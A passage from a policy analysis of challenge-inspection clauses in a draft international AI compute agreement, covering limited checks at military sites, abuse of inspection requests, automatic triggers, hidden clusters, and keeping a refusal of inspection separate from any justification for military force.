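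If a government is that determined, the clause mainly gives the other parties earlier warning. They learn at hour 2 that something is wrong and have about 12 hours before the model is complete. Under the draft, they might learn nothing until hour 24.

### The clause against a compliant military site

Now suppose the building is an air-defence centre full of ordinary servers. It uses 8 megawatts and looks much like an AI cluster from outside. The government can't cut the power without switching off its radar network, so it claims the excuse for essential services and has to allow a limited check by hour 8.

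Two inspectors drive over from a declared data centre. Staff cover the screens and labels, and the inspectors choose 20 server cabinets at random and look inside for AI chips. If a quarter of the cabinets contained them, 20 random choices would miss them all only about 0.3% of the time. The inspectors find none, and the case closes that day without their learning what the radar can detect.

The greater danger is a room that inspectors don't know about, like the hidden lower storey at Nyongbyon. Inspectors can reduce this danger by comparing the electricity entering the building with what the visible equipment could use. Because a site may have hidden rooms, it would also be unwise to assume that a limited check catches nearly every violator.

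The excuse gives violators more time too. The government with the secret cluster could use the excuse and would have completed about 79% of its run by hour 8. If the run had been more than about 72% complete at the start, it would finish before the inspectors arrived. A shorter deadline would help, but inspectors need time to travel, and staff at a military base need time to cover what inspectors shouldn't see.

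Some compliant governments would refuse even the limited check, for example because they feared an air strike and didn't want anyone to confirm what the building was for. They would lose the use of some AI chips despite having done nothing except refuse. That is unfair if the fear is real, but it would harm them much less than full sanctions, and they could still try to rebut the presumption with records.

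### Frivolous requests and spying

Rivals could abuse a clause that shuts down buildings on request. Under the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year, a hostile government could in theory interrupt 20 important projects. It could also name buildings just to see which inspections the host resists most.

The technical head should require evidence beyond the accuser's word, such as unusual power use together with missing chip deliveries. An accuser that makes up evidence should temporarily lose its right to request inspections and should pay for the idle chips. The payment alone wouldn't deter many governments, since pausing 10,000 chips for a day costs less than a fighter jet. Accusers that were honestly mistaken shouldn't be punished, or governments will stop asking for inspections.

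States may also request too few inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections have gone unused when the suspected violator had a powerful protector. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would help small states afraid to accuse a large one.

Automatic triggers need a low rate of false alarms, however. If an agreement monitored 1,000 data centres and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm every month, inspectors would get about 120 false alarms a year. Shutting down a building each time would soon make the system unpopular, and officials might start ignoring alarms. An automatic alarm should first lead to questions and a remote check. The pause should follow only if those fail to explain the alarm, unless the cluster is large enough to finish a banned run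 in the meantime.

Daley describes how fear of spying can make an agreement harder to keep. The inspected state shares less data, which leaves more doubt, so its rivals demand more access. A list of limited checks agreed in advance would slow this escalation, because inspectors couldn't invent a more intrusive demand during a dispute.

Daley also wants the inspected party to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Stored measurements are especially worrying because better AI may later extract secrets from data that looks harmless today. Deleting them after each inspection would protect the host but prevent anyone from re-examining a doubtful case. One compromise is to keep them at the host's site in a container that neither side can open alone. The clause would also have to replace the rule that sends all inspection results to Washington and Beijing, and both could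 instead receive the finding without the raw measurements.

### Hidden sites

A penalty for refusing an inspection helps only if inspectors know which building to inspect. Scher and colleagues would look for hidden clusters using sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews and whistleblowers. They estimate that smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, so sales records alone could miss enough chips for many illegal clusters.

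Strict rules for declared data centres might encourage hidden ones. A government that expects a pause within two hours at any suspected site has a reason to split its chips into groups of 1,000, which are much harder to find. Each group would need 12 days for a banned run, so inspectors would have more time to stop it once they knew where to look, but a group they hadn't found could finish. Groups in different places could also train the same model together and finish sooner, although slow connections between them make this harder.

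The presumed size of a hidden cluster also matters, because it determines how many declared chips the host must switch off. An accuser would be tempted to exaggerate it, so the technical head should use the lowest figure that fits the evidence, such as the number of chips that the building's unexplained electricity use could support.

### Keeping refusal apart from force

A mistaken inference is most dangerous under the draft's article on protective actions. A government that suspects a secret training run may decide for itself that its evidence is credible and bomb the site. The other parties agree in advance not to retaliate if the action meets the article's conditions. The council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

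Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed Iraq's obstruction of inspectors, as a precedent for such actions. The precedent is worrying because that obstruction was almost no evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons. If a government treated a refused inspection under an AI agreement the same way, it could destroy an air-defence centre because the owners declined to show inspectors what was there.

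An agreement can reduce this risk by stating that neither a refusal nor the presumption that follows it counts as credible evidence for using force. An accuser would need independent evidence of a forbidden run, such as captured records, testimony from several insiders, or chips traced to the building. This wouldn't prevent a frightened government from attacking, but the other parties' promise not to retaliate would not cover the attack.

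The speed of AI training makes this rule harder to follow. A government that waits for better evidence may find that the run has finished, and bombing the data centre can't destroy copies of the model held elsewhere. Force would be most useful in the first few hours, when the evidence is weakest. This is a strong reason to rely on pauses and licences that take effect early and that the parties can reverse if those measures turn out to be mistaken.
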